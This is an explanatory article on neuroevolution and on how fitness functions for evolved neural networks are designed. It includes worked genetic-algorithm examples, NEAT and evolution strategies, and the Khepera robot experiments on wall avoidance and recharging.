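# Fitness functions for evolved neural networks: how success is defined, why the results are narrow, and why open-ended goals are hard to specify

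## How a genetic algorithm builds a neural network

Neuroevolution builds artificial neural networks by imitating natural selection, usually with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of random networks, scores each one, discards the low scorers and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. After tens or thousands of rounds, the population may contain a network that balances a pole on a cart, plays a video game or walks a simulated body across rough ground. The fitness function is the rule that determines the score. Copying, altering and discarding work the same way for any task, so the fitness function is the main place where engineers specify what they want a network to do. Researchers have evolved networks since the late 1980s, but neuroevolution has a smaller role today than gradient descent, which produces most networks in use, including large language models.

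### Units, weights and outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small, similar parts, the units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function to give a single output:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The function f is often an S-shaped curve that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. In the simplest design, the threshold unit, f is a step function that outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

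The outputs of some units serve as inputs to others, and units between the network's inputs and its outputs are called hidden units. In a controller, the inputs are sensor readings and the outputs are movements of a wheel or joint. The computer repeats the whole calculation at every moment of the task. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (Yao, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, distinguishes feedforward networks, in which numbers flow one way, from recurrent networks, in which some connections loop back and give the network a simple memory. Once engineers have fixed the wiring, the weights and biases alone determine what the network does. A small controller has a few dozen of them, and a network that plays video games from the screen image may have millions.

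### The steps of the algorithm

John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the 1970s. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2025 textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, describes a simple version for neural networks. The algorithm tests 100 random sets of weights on the task, keeps the best 20, makes 80 new sets from those, and tests again.

A genome is a list of numbers that encodes one network's weights. Early programs wrote each weight in binary, with perhaps four bits per weight. Yao explains that with too few bits, the right weights may be impossible to represent, while too many make the genome so long that the search becomes slow. Later programs mostly store the weights as ordinary decimal numbers. To evaluate a genome, the computer builds the network, runs it on the task and records a single number, such as how many time steps passed before the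 pole fell.

Selection then determines which genomes reproduce. In tournament selection, the program draws a few genomes at random and the highest-scoring one becomes a parent. Truncation selection takes the top fraction of the population as parents. According to the textbook's second chapter, *The Basics*, truncation often makes the population converge quickly and lose variety. Many programs also copy the best genome unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism, so that the best network so far isn't lost by chance.

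Crossover makes a child from two parents. In one-point crossover, the child takes one parent's numbers up to a random position and the other parent's numbers after it. In uniform crossover, each number is equally likely to come from either parent. Mutation then adds a small random amount to some or all of the child's numbers. Crossover can only reshuffle values that the population already contains, so new values must come from mutation. The program repeats the cycle until a network reaches a target score or the computing budget runs out.

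### One generation with numbers

For example, a genetic algorithm could evolve a single threshold unit with two inputs to compute logical AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each genome consists of three numbers, two weights and a bias. Its score is the number of correct answers on the four possible input pairs. Four random genomes might score as follows.

| Genome | w₁ | w₂ | b | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 | Score |
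|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For inputs 0 and 1, genome A's total is 1.0 × 0 + 1.0 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The total is above zero, so the output is 1, which is wrong. Genome B outputs 0 in every case and gets three out of four right. Genome C responds to its inputs and also gets one case wrong, so the fitness function gives B and C the same score.

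B and C share the top score, and the program keeps one of them, say C, unchanged. It fills the other places with children, whose parents it picks in tournaments of two. A beats D by 2 to 1, and B beats D by 3 to 1. One-point crossover after the second number combines both weights from A with the bias from B to give the child (1.0, 1.0, −0.9). Its outputs are the same as A's, so its score is still 2. Mutation then adds −0.3 to the bias, and the child becomes (1.0, 1.0, −1.2). The four totals are now −1.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8, so the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 4.

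Real runs are seldom so quick, since most mutations change nothing or do harm. In large problems, as in this example, a genome can be one small change away from a perfect answer and still score lower than a useless one. The child scored 2 before its mutation, less than genome B.

### Evolving the wiring as well

A single threshold unit can compute AND, but it cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The four cases would require b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is zero or more. That contradicts the fourth condition. Mutating the weights therefore cannot make the unit compute XOR, and the network needs a hidden unit.

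Engineers can choose a network's wiring by trial and error and evolve only the weights, or they can evolve both. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method for evolving both. Researchers have since built many other methods on it. A NEAT genome is a list of connections. Each entry records where the connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is active, and a serial number. Besides changing weights, mutation can add a connection between two units or insert a new unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, the program switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

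Crossover is harder when the wiring varies, but even two networks with the same wiring may hold the same three hidden units in different orders, such as A-B-C and C-B-A. Crossing them can produce C-B-C, which has lost A. There are n! possible orders for n hidden units, which is six for three units and more than three million for ten. Stanley and Miikkulainen address this by giving each new connection the next free serial number, which they call a historical marking. The connection keeps its number whenever it is copied, so entries with the same number come from the same ancestor. The program lines up these matching entries and takes one of the two at random. If only one parent has an entry, the child inherits it only when that parent has the higher score.

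A new unit usually lowers the score at first, because its weights have had no time to adjust, and ordinary selection would soon delete it. NEAT protects such newcomers by sorting the population into species. The distance between two genomes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E and D count the connections that have no match in the other genome (at the end of the list and in the middle of it), W is the average difference between the weights of matching connections, N is the length of the longer genome, and the c's are constants that the engineers set. Genomes closer than a threshold belong to one species, and the program divides each network's score by the number of members in its species. Suppose ten networks of one species score 8 each and two networks of another score 5 each. The adjusted scores are 0.8 and 2.5, the species totals are 8 and 5, and the two species receive places in the next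 generation in the ratio 8 to 5. Without the division the ratio would be 80 to 10.

NEAT also starts every run with no hidden units, so the search begins with few weights and structure grows only where it raises the score. It solved XOR in all 100 runs, taking 32 generations on average and using between two and three hidden units, though one would have been enough. On a pole-balancing task, Stanley and Miikkulainen found it five times faster than the best method with fixed wiring and 25 times faster than an earlier method that also evolved the wiring. They also removed its components one at a time and found each was necessary.

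Listing every connection in a large network is unwieldy, so a genome can instead hold a compact rule that generates them all. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, Stanley (2006) proposed the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a brightness. Running it on every point of a grid draws an image at any resolution. Its units draw on a set of different functions. A bell curve makes a pattern symmetrical, a sine wave makes it repeat, and feeding one into the other makes patterns that do both. NEAT can evolve CPPNs with little change, because it only has to give each new unit a random function from the set.

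A CPPN can also set the connection weights of a neural network. In HyperNEAT, a method from 2009, engineers assign each unit of a large network a position in space, and the CPPN takes the positions of two units and returns the weight of the connection between them. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million connections between them, and a CPPN defined by a few dozen numbers can set all their weights.

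### Why one number per network is enough

Gradient descent works on a single network. It starts from random weights, measures the error E on examples with known answers, and computes for every weight how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step downhill:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass through the network, so a network with a million weights gets a million separate corrections at each step.

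The method needs a score with a usable slope, and many scores have none. In the AND example, if both weights stay at 1.0 and only the bias varies, the score is 1 when the bias is above 0, 2 between 0 and −1, 4 between −1 and −2, and 3 below that. Within each range the slope is zero, so it gives no direction in which to move the bias. Engineers can often fix this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve and the count of correct answers with a squared error, but they need to know the right output for every case. When a simulated robot falls over after 300 time steps, nobody can look up the correct motor command for step 40. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains networks from rewards, estimates slopes for such tasks, but *The Basics* notes that the estimates can be very noisy when rewards are rare or come late.

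A genetic algorithm needs only one total score per network, not slopes. Tournament and truncation selection use only the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not affect selection. Yao notes that the fitness function need not even be continuous. Engineers can therefore score anything a program can measure, such as points in a game, distance walked, the number of connections, or accuracy after some of the units have failed. A person can also score the networks by eye, as in Stanley's experiments with images.

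Genetic algorithms get one number for an entire trial, which is far less guidance than the slope gradient descent gets for every weight, so they do worse on tasks that gradient descent can also handle. The textbook's third chapter, *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, compares methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with one run for each. Backpropagation reached 98.9% accuracy on new digits, a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4%, and more elaborate evolutionary methods reached 96% to 98%.

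### Evolution strategies

Some of those closer results came from evolution strategies, a family of methods that people easily confuse with genetic algorithms. The version of Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, keeps one central network. In each round the program makes many copies of it, adds random changes to each copy's weights, scores the copies and then throws all of them away. What remains is an average of the random changes, with the scores as weighting, and the central network moves in that direction:

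θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here θ is the list of weights, ε₁ to εₙ are the random changes, σ scales them, F₁ to Fₙ are the scores and α is the step size. For example, a network might have a single weight of 2.0, with σ = 0.1 and two copies with changes of +1 and −1. The copies then have weights of 2.1 and 1.9. If they score 5 and 3, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2, division by nσ = 0.2 gives 10, and with α = 0.01 the central weight rises by 0.1 to 2.1. The lower-scoring copy affects the update by reducing the sum from 5 to 2, whereas a genetic algorithm would have dropped that copy.

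Averaging over random changes also smooths out a score that changes in steps. If the bias in the AND example is −0.9, some of the altered copies fall below −1 and score 4. The average score rises as the central value approaches −1, which gives the program a slope to climb where the raw score is flat. This is why many researchers consider evolution strategies essentially a gradient method. Unlike a genetic algorithm, which can keep several quite different kinds of network at once, this version of evolution strategies has only one centre.

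Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI wanted evolution strategies to run fast. Computers that share the same random number tables can reconstruct each other's changes to the network, so they need to send each other only a single score for each network they test. With 1,440 processors working in parallel, the program trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari video games, one hour of evolution strategies beat a day of A3C, a well-known reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and did worse on 28. The method was unreliable at first because in some games the altered networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen. The team had to change how the network scaled its numbers before the copies behaved differently enough to tell apart. Other researchers have since applied evolution strategies to language models.

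### From small networks to Atari games

The first applications, in the late 1980s, mostly evolved the weights of a network with fixed wiring. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989), in *Designing Application-Specific Neural Networks Using the Genetic Algorithm*, instead used a genetic algorithm to choose the layers, connections and learning settings, and backpropagation to train the weights. Their fitness function was a weighted sum of criteria such as learning speed, accuracy on new cases and number of connections, with weights set by the user. When they selected for perfect learning and few connections on a small digit-recognition task, the best network had three connections per unit and learned rather slowly. When they scored learning speed alone, the best network learned much faster but had almost ten times as many connections per unit. Some of these small experiments took a week or longer.

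Ten years later, Yao found no overall winner between evolution and backpropagation. In one study Yao reviewed, a genetic algorithm took 3 hours 20 minutes on three tests, while a gradient method took 23 hours 40 minutes. Another study found that a genetic algorithm followed by backpropagation was at best as efficient as fast versions of backpropagation on very small networks, and far less efficient on larger ones. Yao attributed the disagreement partly to studies that compared a modern algorithm of one kind with an outdated one of the other, as often happened.

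*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tried a simple genetic algorithm on a network with more than four million weights, though many researchers had assumed it would fail on networks with millions of weights. The network turned the screen image of an Atari game into joystick actions, and the fitness function was the game score. The algorithm was about as simple as the one above. It used a population of 1,000, truncation selection and random changes to all the weights, kept the best network unchanged, and did not use crossover. Because luck affects game scores, the program tested each of the ten best networks 30 more times before choosing the best one.

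The team compared the genetic algorithm's results on 13 games with published results for evolution strategies and two reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A3C. They also tried random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best. Six of the games show the range of results.

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
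| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

Across the 13 games, A3C came first on four and each of the other three trained methods came first on three. The team acknowledged that the comparison is rough, since DQN had trained on a fifth as many frames and the A3C scores came from a different starting procedure. Random search beat DQN on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, which suggests that those games were easier than the leading methods' low scores had implied. The genetic algorithm still beat random search on every game, so selection helped. On a simulated walking humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and performed slightly worse.

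### Neuroevolution in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 results did not displace gradient training. Large language models and image generators learn by gradient descent from enormous collections of examples. With that much data, a method that computes a slope for every weight is hard to beat. Neuroevolution remains an active but smaller field. In November 2025, Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, announced a textbook written with Risi, Tang and Ha, which he described as the first of its kind and which has a free online edition.

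Much of the current work uses evolution to set what gradient descent does not. The chapter *Optimization of Neural Network Designs* describes evolving the learning settings, the function f inside the units, and the loss function, which is the error formula that gradient descent minimises. One evolved loss function penalises answers that are extremely close to correct. An engineer would be unlikely to design it that way, but the penalty discourages a network from memorising its examples and improves accuracy on new ones. Researchers also use neuroevolution to study biological questions. *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, also from the textbook, covers simulations of how brains and behaviours such as herding and hunting may have arisen.

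Researchers still evolve small controllers of the classic kind. Zipor (2026), in *Neuromorphic Control for 3D Navigation in Minecraft Using Genetic Algorithms*, used tournaments, mutation and elitism to evolve a network with 33 inputs, 32 hidden units and four outputs to jump across gaps in Minecraft. Other researchers combine evolution with learning. Ge and Cheng (2026), in *Neuroevolution Arena*, simulated a world of up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network, for 50,000 generations. Populations whose networks also learned by reinforcement during their lifetimes reached higher fitness in training than populations that only evolved. When Ge and Cheng froze the networks and let them compete for space, the winner depended heavily on which training run a network came from. With three runs per condition, they declined to name a best method.

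## What a fitness function measures

In mathematical terms, a fitness function is a function F that assigns one real number to each genome, and the genetic algorithm searches for genomes with a high F. For a controller, the number usually comes from a trial of N time steps. The computer works out a momentary score f(t) at each step and takes the average:

F = (1/N) · (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(N))

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) reviews several dozen experiments with evolved robot controllers and writes most of the scores in this form. Other scores have no f(t) and depend only on the state at the end of the trial, such as how many objects the robot has carried to a nest.

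A fitness score is a measurement, and luck affects it. In the Minecraft experiment, Zipor at first tested many controllers at once over a computer network. Because of network delays, the same controller would clear a jump in one trial and miss it in the next, so the scores reflected the delays more than the controllers' weights. Zipor then tested the controllers one at a time and averaged several trials of each.

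### Objective, stopping test, reward and biological fitness

The objective is what the engineer wants, for example a robot that explores a building without hitting anything. The fitness function is a formula made of quantities a program can measure, and no known procedure derives it from the objective. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, describe the usual practice as trial and error, in which engineers write a function from experience, try it out and adjust it when the robots don't behave as intended.

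A separate rule determines when the run stops. Selection only compares networks with each other, so it could go on forever, and somebody has to decide what is good enough. According to Floreano and Urzelai, runs commonly stop when a network with the desired characteristics appears or when scores stop rising. Changing the rule changes how long the run lasts but not which networks reproduce during it.

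Reinforcement learning algorithms, unlike genetic algorithms, receive a reward at every time step and use the timing to work out which actions to encourage. Meliani, Slimani and Khoulji (2026), in *NEAT-NC*, applied both methods to one task, steering a simulated robot through a maze, and their set-up makes the relation clear. Their fitness function is the sum of the step rewards over a trial. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum,

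r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + …

in which a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that comes 100 steps later counts for about 3.7. Meliani and colleagues set γ to 1, so every reward counted in full and both methods had the same total to maximise. The reinforcement learning algorithm still received up to 1,000 separate rewards per trial instead of only the total.

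In biology, an organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it leaves. Biologists count the offspring afterwards, whereas a genetic algorithm calculates a fitness score first and uses it to allocate offspring. Floreano and Urzelai note that nature has no explicit fitness function. Some artificial life simulations come closer to nature by letting an organism reproduce whenever its energy passes a threshold, without ranking the organisms. If a program instead chose parents at random, only genetic drift would remain, which is the undirected change that chance produces in any population.

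### A robot that avoids walls

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) evolved a controller on a real robot, when nearly all such work was done in simulation. The robot, a Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across and weighs 70 g. It has two motor-driven wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. They put it in a looping corridor, 8 to 12 cm wide, inside a box of about 80 by 50 cm. They wanted it to explore as much as possible without touching the walls.

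The population consisted of 80 networks, which took turns controlling the same robot. Each had 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds in all. Between trials the computer drove the wheels at random speeds for 5 seconds, so that a network did not simply inherit a good or bad position from the one before. That adds up to about 39 minutes per generation and about 65 hours for the full 100 generations. The score at each step was

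f = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

and all three quantities run from 0 to 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, taking direction into account. It is 0 when both wheels turn equally fast in the same direction and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The last quantity, i, is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which is near 0 in open space and near 1 against a wall. The first factor therefore rewards speed, the second rewards driving straight and the third rewards keeping away from obstacles. The robot can measure all three itself, so the experiment could run for days without an observer.

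A robot that spins on the spot at full speed in open space has V = 1, Δv = 1 and i = 0, so its score is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. A robot pressed against a wall with its wheels slipping at full speed has V = 1, Δv = 0 and i = 1, so its score is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A robot that drives straight at full speed in open space scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a single zero makes the whole score zero. If it averaged them instead, the spinning robot and the one at the wall would each score 0.67.

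The table adds a robot that stands still and shows what happens if the designer leaves out one factor.

| Robot | Full formula | Without V | Without 1 − √Δv | Without 1 − i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning on the spot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pressed against a wall, wheels slipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Standing still in open space | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving straight in open space | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With any one factor missing, a useless behaviour ties with the right one in the ideal case, and in the real corridor it would win. No robot could score 1 there, because it had to turn and was always close to some wall. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Floreano and Mondada's later review of their own work, gives 0.3 as the highest score any robot reached. A robot driving with V = 0.6, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.375 would get that score (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.3). Suppose a robot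 that stands still and one that spins have the same sensor reading as this driver. Without the speed factor, the driver scores 0.5 and the robot standing still scores 0.625. Without the factor for straight driving, the driver scores 0.375 and the spinning robot scores 0.625. Without the sensor factor, the driver scores 0.48 and a robot pressed against the wall scores 1.

The square root makes the penalty for small differences between the wheels much larger. A difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20%, compared with 4% without the root. Nelson and colleagues describe a close variant by Lund and Miglino from 1996 that squares the difference instead, so the same slight curve would lower the score by less than 0.2%. Lund and Miglino's robots also drove reliably and avoided obstacles, so the exact penalty for curving does not seem to have been critical.

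### What the formula left open

Most robots in the first generations spun in place. The best ones drove straight at about 2 mm per second, which gave them a low fitness score, but one above zero. By about the 50th generation the best robots drove smooth laps of the corridor without hitting anything, and after that only their speed increased.

The best robots peaked at 48 mm per second and never reached the maximum of 80, even when Floreano and Mondada continued a run to 200 generations. The fitness formula alone favours full speed, but the network received new sensor readings only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would travel 24 mm between readings, in a corridor that left it between 25 and 65 mm of free space. Faster robots would often have hit a wall before they could detect it. The robots also always evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front, although the formula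 scores both directions equally. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners, and selection soon removed them.

Floreano and Mondada compared their robots with a simple hand-designed controller, in which each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other. A robot with this controller stops when two opposite sensors are equally active, as in a symmetrical corner. The evolved networks did not get stuck there, because their outputs also depended on what the wheels had just done. They also worked with new objects, different lighting and other Khepera robots. Even with a precise score, the corridor and the robot's body determined part of the solution.

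### The battery experiment

Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, went on to loosen the score deliberately. They moved the Khepera to a square arena of about 40 by 45 cm and gave it a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. In one corner they painted a patch of floor black and put a small tower of lamps above it. Whenever the robot crossed the patch, its battery was full again at once. They dropped the factor for driving straight, which left

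f = V (1 − i)

The formula has no terms for the battery, the light or the charger, and the robot earned no fitness for steps it spent on the black patch. As Floreano and Mondada pointed out, a robot could do reasonably well by spinning far from the walls.

The robot could score higher by recharging because of how Floreano and Mondada calculated the score. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first, and the program always divided the total by 150. A robot that spun perfectly and never recharged ran for only 50 steps, so it could score at most 50/150, or 0.33. One that parked on the charger ran for all 150 steps but scored nothing while it was there. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest score possible in practice was 0.7, and only a robot that repeatedly returned to the charger and left again could come near it.

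The run lasted ten days and covered 240 generations of 100 networks each. The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena at nearly full speed and kept off the charger while its battery was full. It returned to the charger with about five steps of charge left, then turned round and drove out again. In tests with the light switched off, it circled in the middle of the arena when its battery ran low. When Floreano and Mondada moved the light to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot drove to the light and stayed there until its energy ran out.

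Returning to the charger thus helped a robot score highly, although it was not part of the formula. The designers had built it into the experiment in other ways. They tied the length of a robot's life to the charger, added up the score over that life and marked the charger's location with the only light in the room. Floreano and Mondada attributed the advantage of recharging to the variable length of life. They also changed the arena, the sensors and the network, which grew from 20 evolved numbers to 102, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of the simpler formula.

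Robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly when the arena had obstacles from the start. Floreano and Mondada then added the obstacles only after the robots had learned to recharge. That run took almost 1,000 hours, and the best robots still found the charger from only a few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada suggested that networks that also learned during their lifetimes might do better.

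### How much of the solution the designer writes in

Nelson and colleagues sorted fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution. They reasoned that a robot has learned more of a skill by itself if it evolved that skill from a score with little built-in knowledge. Their central distinction is between behavioural terms, which measure how the robot acts, and aggregate terms, which measure what it has achieved, by whatever means.

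For example, an engineer who wants robots to avoid obstacles could give points for turning whenever the front sensors detect something. This term is behavioural, because the engineer assumes that turning at that moment prevents collisions, and the robots evolve to turn whether or not it does. Counting collisions instead leaves the robots free to slow down, reverse or stay in the open. For a robot that gathers objects, the number of objects in the nest at the end of the trial is an aggregate term, and points for facing an object would be behavioural.

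Nelson and colleagues built seven classes from these two kinds of term and from ways of changing the task during a run. The table lists them from the most built-in knowledge to the least, with the number of studies the survey places in each.

| Class | What the score measures | Built-in knowledge | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Match with known correct outputs, such as recordings of a human driver | Very high | None listed |
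| Behavioural | Only how the robot acts | High | 10 |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, harder ones later | Moderate to high | 5 |
| Tailored | Behavioural terms together with full or partial success | Moderate | 24 |
| Environmental incremental | Performance in surroundings that get harder | Moderate | 2 |
| Competitive | Performance against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate | 2 |
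| Aggregate | Only success or failure at the whole task | Very low | 10 |

Behavioural and tailored functions account for 34 of the 53 studies. The survey places both Khepera experiments in the behavioural class because wheel speeds and sensor readings describe what the robot is doing at each moment. That label fits the wall-avoidance task well but is less informative about the battery task, where no term measures the most interesting behaviour. Nelson and colleagues accept that designers also add knowledge when they choose sensors, surroundings and starting conditions, but their classes cover only the fitness function.

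Fitness functions for the same task can fall into different classes. Gomi and Ide (1998) evolved a walking gait for a six-legged robot with a fitness function that multiplied four behavioural factors, which counted leg strides and penalised overloaded motors, tilting and scraping the belly on the floor. Nelson and colleagues note that other researchers have evolved gaits with aggregate functions.

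Some terms in a fitness function contain more of the designer's knowledge of the task than they appear to. Giving a robot points for ending up close to a lamp, for example, builds in the assumption that closer is better. In a building with corridors, the robot may have to move away from the lamp to reach it. Because scores for partial success contain such assumptions, Nelson and colleagues count them as tailored rather than purely aggregate.

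### Fitness Space

Floreano and Urzelai proposed a different scheme, Fitness Space, which places a fitness function on three scales instead of in one class.

The functional–behavioural scale distinguishes scores that measure the causes of a robot's behaviour from scores that measure its effects. A functional score measures how the controller works. In an early experiment with a walking robot, researchers rewarded networks whose outputs oscillated at a chosen frequency and amplitude, because they already knew which rhythm would make the legs walk. A behavioural score measures effects, such as the distance walked. Using a functional score can produce a close match to the intended movement, but the score doesn't change if a worn wheel pulls the robot to one side. A behavioural score does reflect the worn wheel, but the robot may end up crawling instead of walking. "Behavioural" has a wider meaning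 here than in the seven classes, where distance walked would be an aggregate term.

The external–internal scale depends on whether the robot can measure the quantities with its own sensors. A robot can read its own battery level, but measuring its exact distance from a wall requires a camera or another instrument outside the robot. The difference is easy to overlook in a simulation, because the program has access to everything, but it matters when engineers want to continue evolution on a real robot.

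The explicit–implicit scale reflects how many requirements the designer imposes. Floreano and Urzelai suggest counting a fitness function's components as a rough indicator, with more components meaning a more explicit function.

They illustrate the scales with two imagined scores for a walking robot. The detailed score multiplies the distance covered by the reading of a belly sensor, which shows whether the robot is off the floor, then adds twice the match with a chosen leg rhythm. The simple score adds the same belly reading to the activity of the motors. The detailed score may produce an efficient gait, but it needs an instrument to measure distance and probably more generations and a larger population. The simple score works on any robot with the right sensors, but may produce robots that dance in place.

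The two Khepera experiments are close together on these scales. Both formulas use only wheel speeds and sensor readings, which Floreano and Urzelai count as behavioural in their examples and which the robot measures itself. The experiments differ on the third scale, where the wall-avoidance formula has three components and the battery formula has two. This difference is small compared with the difference in what the robots learned, much of which came from the arena, the battery and the rule for ending a trial. The scales do not cover these factors. Floreano and Urzelai compare only experiments that are identical except for the score, and these two do not meet that condition.

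### Guidance and prescription

A detailed score is useful because it can rank networks that all perform poorly. If the score counts only objects delivered to a nest, every network in a random population will very likely score zero, and selection cannot begin (the bootstrap problem). Points for approaching an object or picking it up would separate the slightly better networks from the rest. But the designer then has to know in advance how to do the task, and selection favours robots that do it that way.

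At the extreme, a fitness function specifies the behaviour so closely that evolution has hardly anything left to find. Nelson and colleagues cite an eight-legged robot by Jakobi (1998), whose fitness function had four cases. It rewarded moving forward when nothing was near, turning one way or the other when a side sensor detected an object, and backing up when the bumper touched something. The robot learned to do this, but they judged that Jakobi had in effect "programmed" the solution "in a roundabout way".

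A detailed score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2000; also described by Nelson and colleagues) used four different scores to evolve controllers that pushed a box towards a light. The simplest score was the distance the box had moved minus half the final distance between the box and the robot. Another used the same quantities, calculated at every step. The other two rewarded what a good pusher presumably does, such as keeping the front sensors active, facing the light or driving fast and straight. All four runs settled on a solution within 250 generations, and the simplest score produced the best robots. The evidence comes from a single task, but it is unusually direct because the researchers varied the score and compared the results.

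Researchers disagree about whether more terms help or hinder the start of a run. Nelson and colleagues recommend tailored functions to help a population start improving. Floreano and Urzelai warn that extra terms can make a problem too hard for an initial random population, and that the designer must decide how to weight and combine them. Both can be right, because the effect of a term depends on how it enters the formula. Adding points for partial progress makes it easier for a random network to score something, while multiplying the rest of the formula by a new term adds a condition and makes scoring harder. In the wall-avoidance formula, the factor for straight driving reduced a fast-spinning robot's score to zero, although the robot was moving and keeping clear of the walls.

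A score with a single term can sometimes be enough for a task with several stages. Floreano and Urzelai gave a Khepera robot one point for every step it spent in a grey area under a lit lamp. The lamp was off at the start, and the robot had to switch it on by crossing a black area at the other end of the arena. It earned no points for finding the switch, avoiding walls or following the light. Networks whose weights changed during the trial according to evolved rules scored about 0.6, where 1 would mean spending the whole trial under the lit lamp. Networks with fixed weights scored about 0.5. With a more compact genome, which gave all connections into a unit the same fixed strength, networks scored zero in every generation. So whether a sparse score is enough also depends on what networks the genome can describe.

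### Hand-tailored scores in 2026

Engineers still write fitness functions by hand. Two experiments from 2026 use functions with many terms, and both functions are tailored under the seven-class scheme.

Zipor describes the Minecraft score in words, without a formula. A controller earns points for progress, exploring new areas and staying alive, and the reward rises more steeply as the controller nears the goal. It gets a large bonus for touching the goal and another for setting a record time. It loses points for dying early or staying stuck for the whole trial. Because of the record bonus, the score depends partly on earlier controllers' times, so an identical run could score lower later in the experiment.

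Zipor also enforced movement through the controls instead of the score. The program held the sprint key down at all times, because networks able to stand still would have produced what Zipor calls "coward policies". The Khepera formula discouraged standing still through its speed factor. Preventing a controller from stopping is more reliable than penalising it for stopping, but the controller can then never learn when stopping would be sensible.

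Meliani and colleagues publish their full formula. The robot has at most 1,000 steps to get through a maze, sometimes with moving obstacles, and its score is the sum of five terms.

| Term | Points | When |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5,000 + 5 × (1,000 − t) | On reaching the goal at step t |
| Displacement | Distance moved in the direction of the goal | Every step |
| Smoothness | −0.05 × turning speed | Every step |
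| Collision | −100, and the trial ends | On hitting an obstacle |
| "See goal" zone | 10 | Inside a marked area near the end of the maze |

A robot that reaches the goal at step 400 receives 5,000 + 5 × 600 = 8,000 points from the goal term. One that gets 300 units closer and then crashes has about 200 points, while one that never moves has none. Because the displacement term makes a failed attempt score higher than no attempt, selection can favor robots that get closer to the goal long before any robot reaches it.

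The displacement term measures progress in a straight line, so a robot loses points whenever the maze forces it away from the goal. One of the three mazes is S-shaped, which makes detours likely. The marked zone offsets part of this loss. Meliani and colleagues placed it after the last obstacle or in the last corridor, depending on the maze, to guide robots to where the goal is in view. Placing the zone requires knowing the route, so a new maze would need a new zone.

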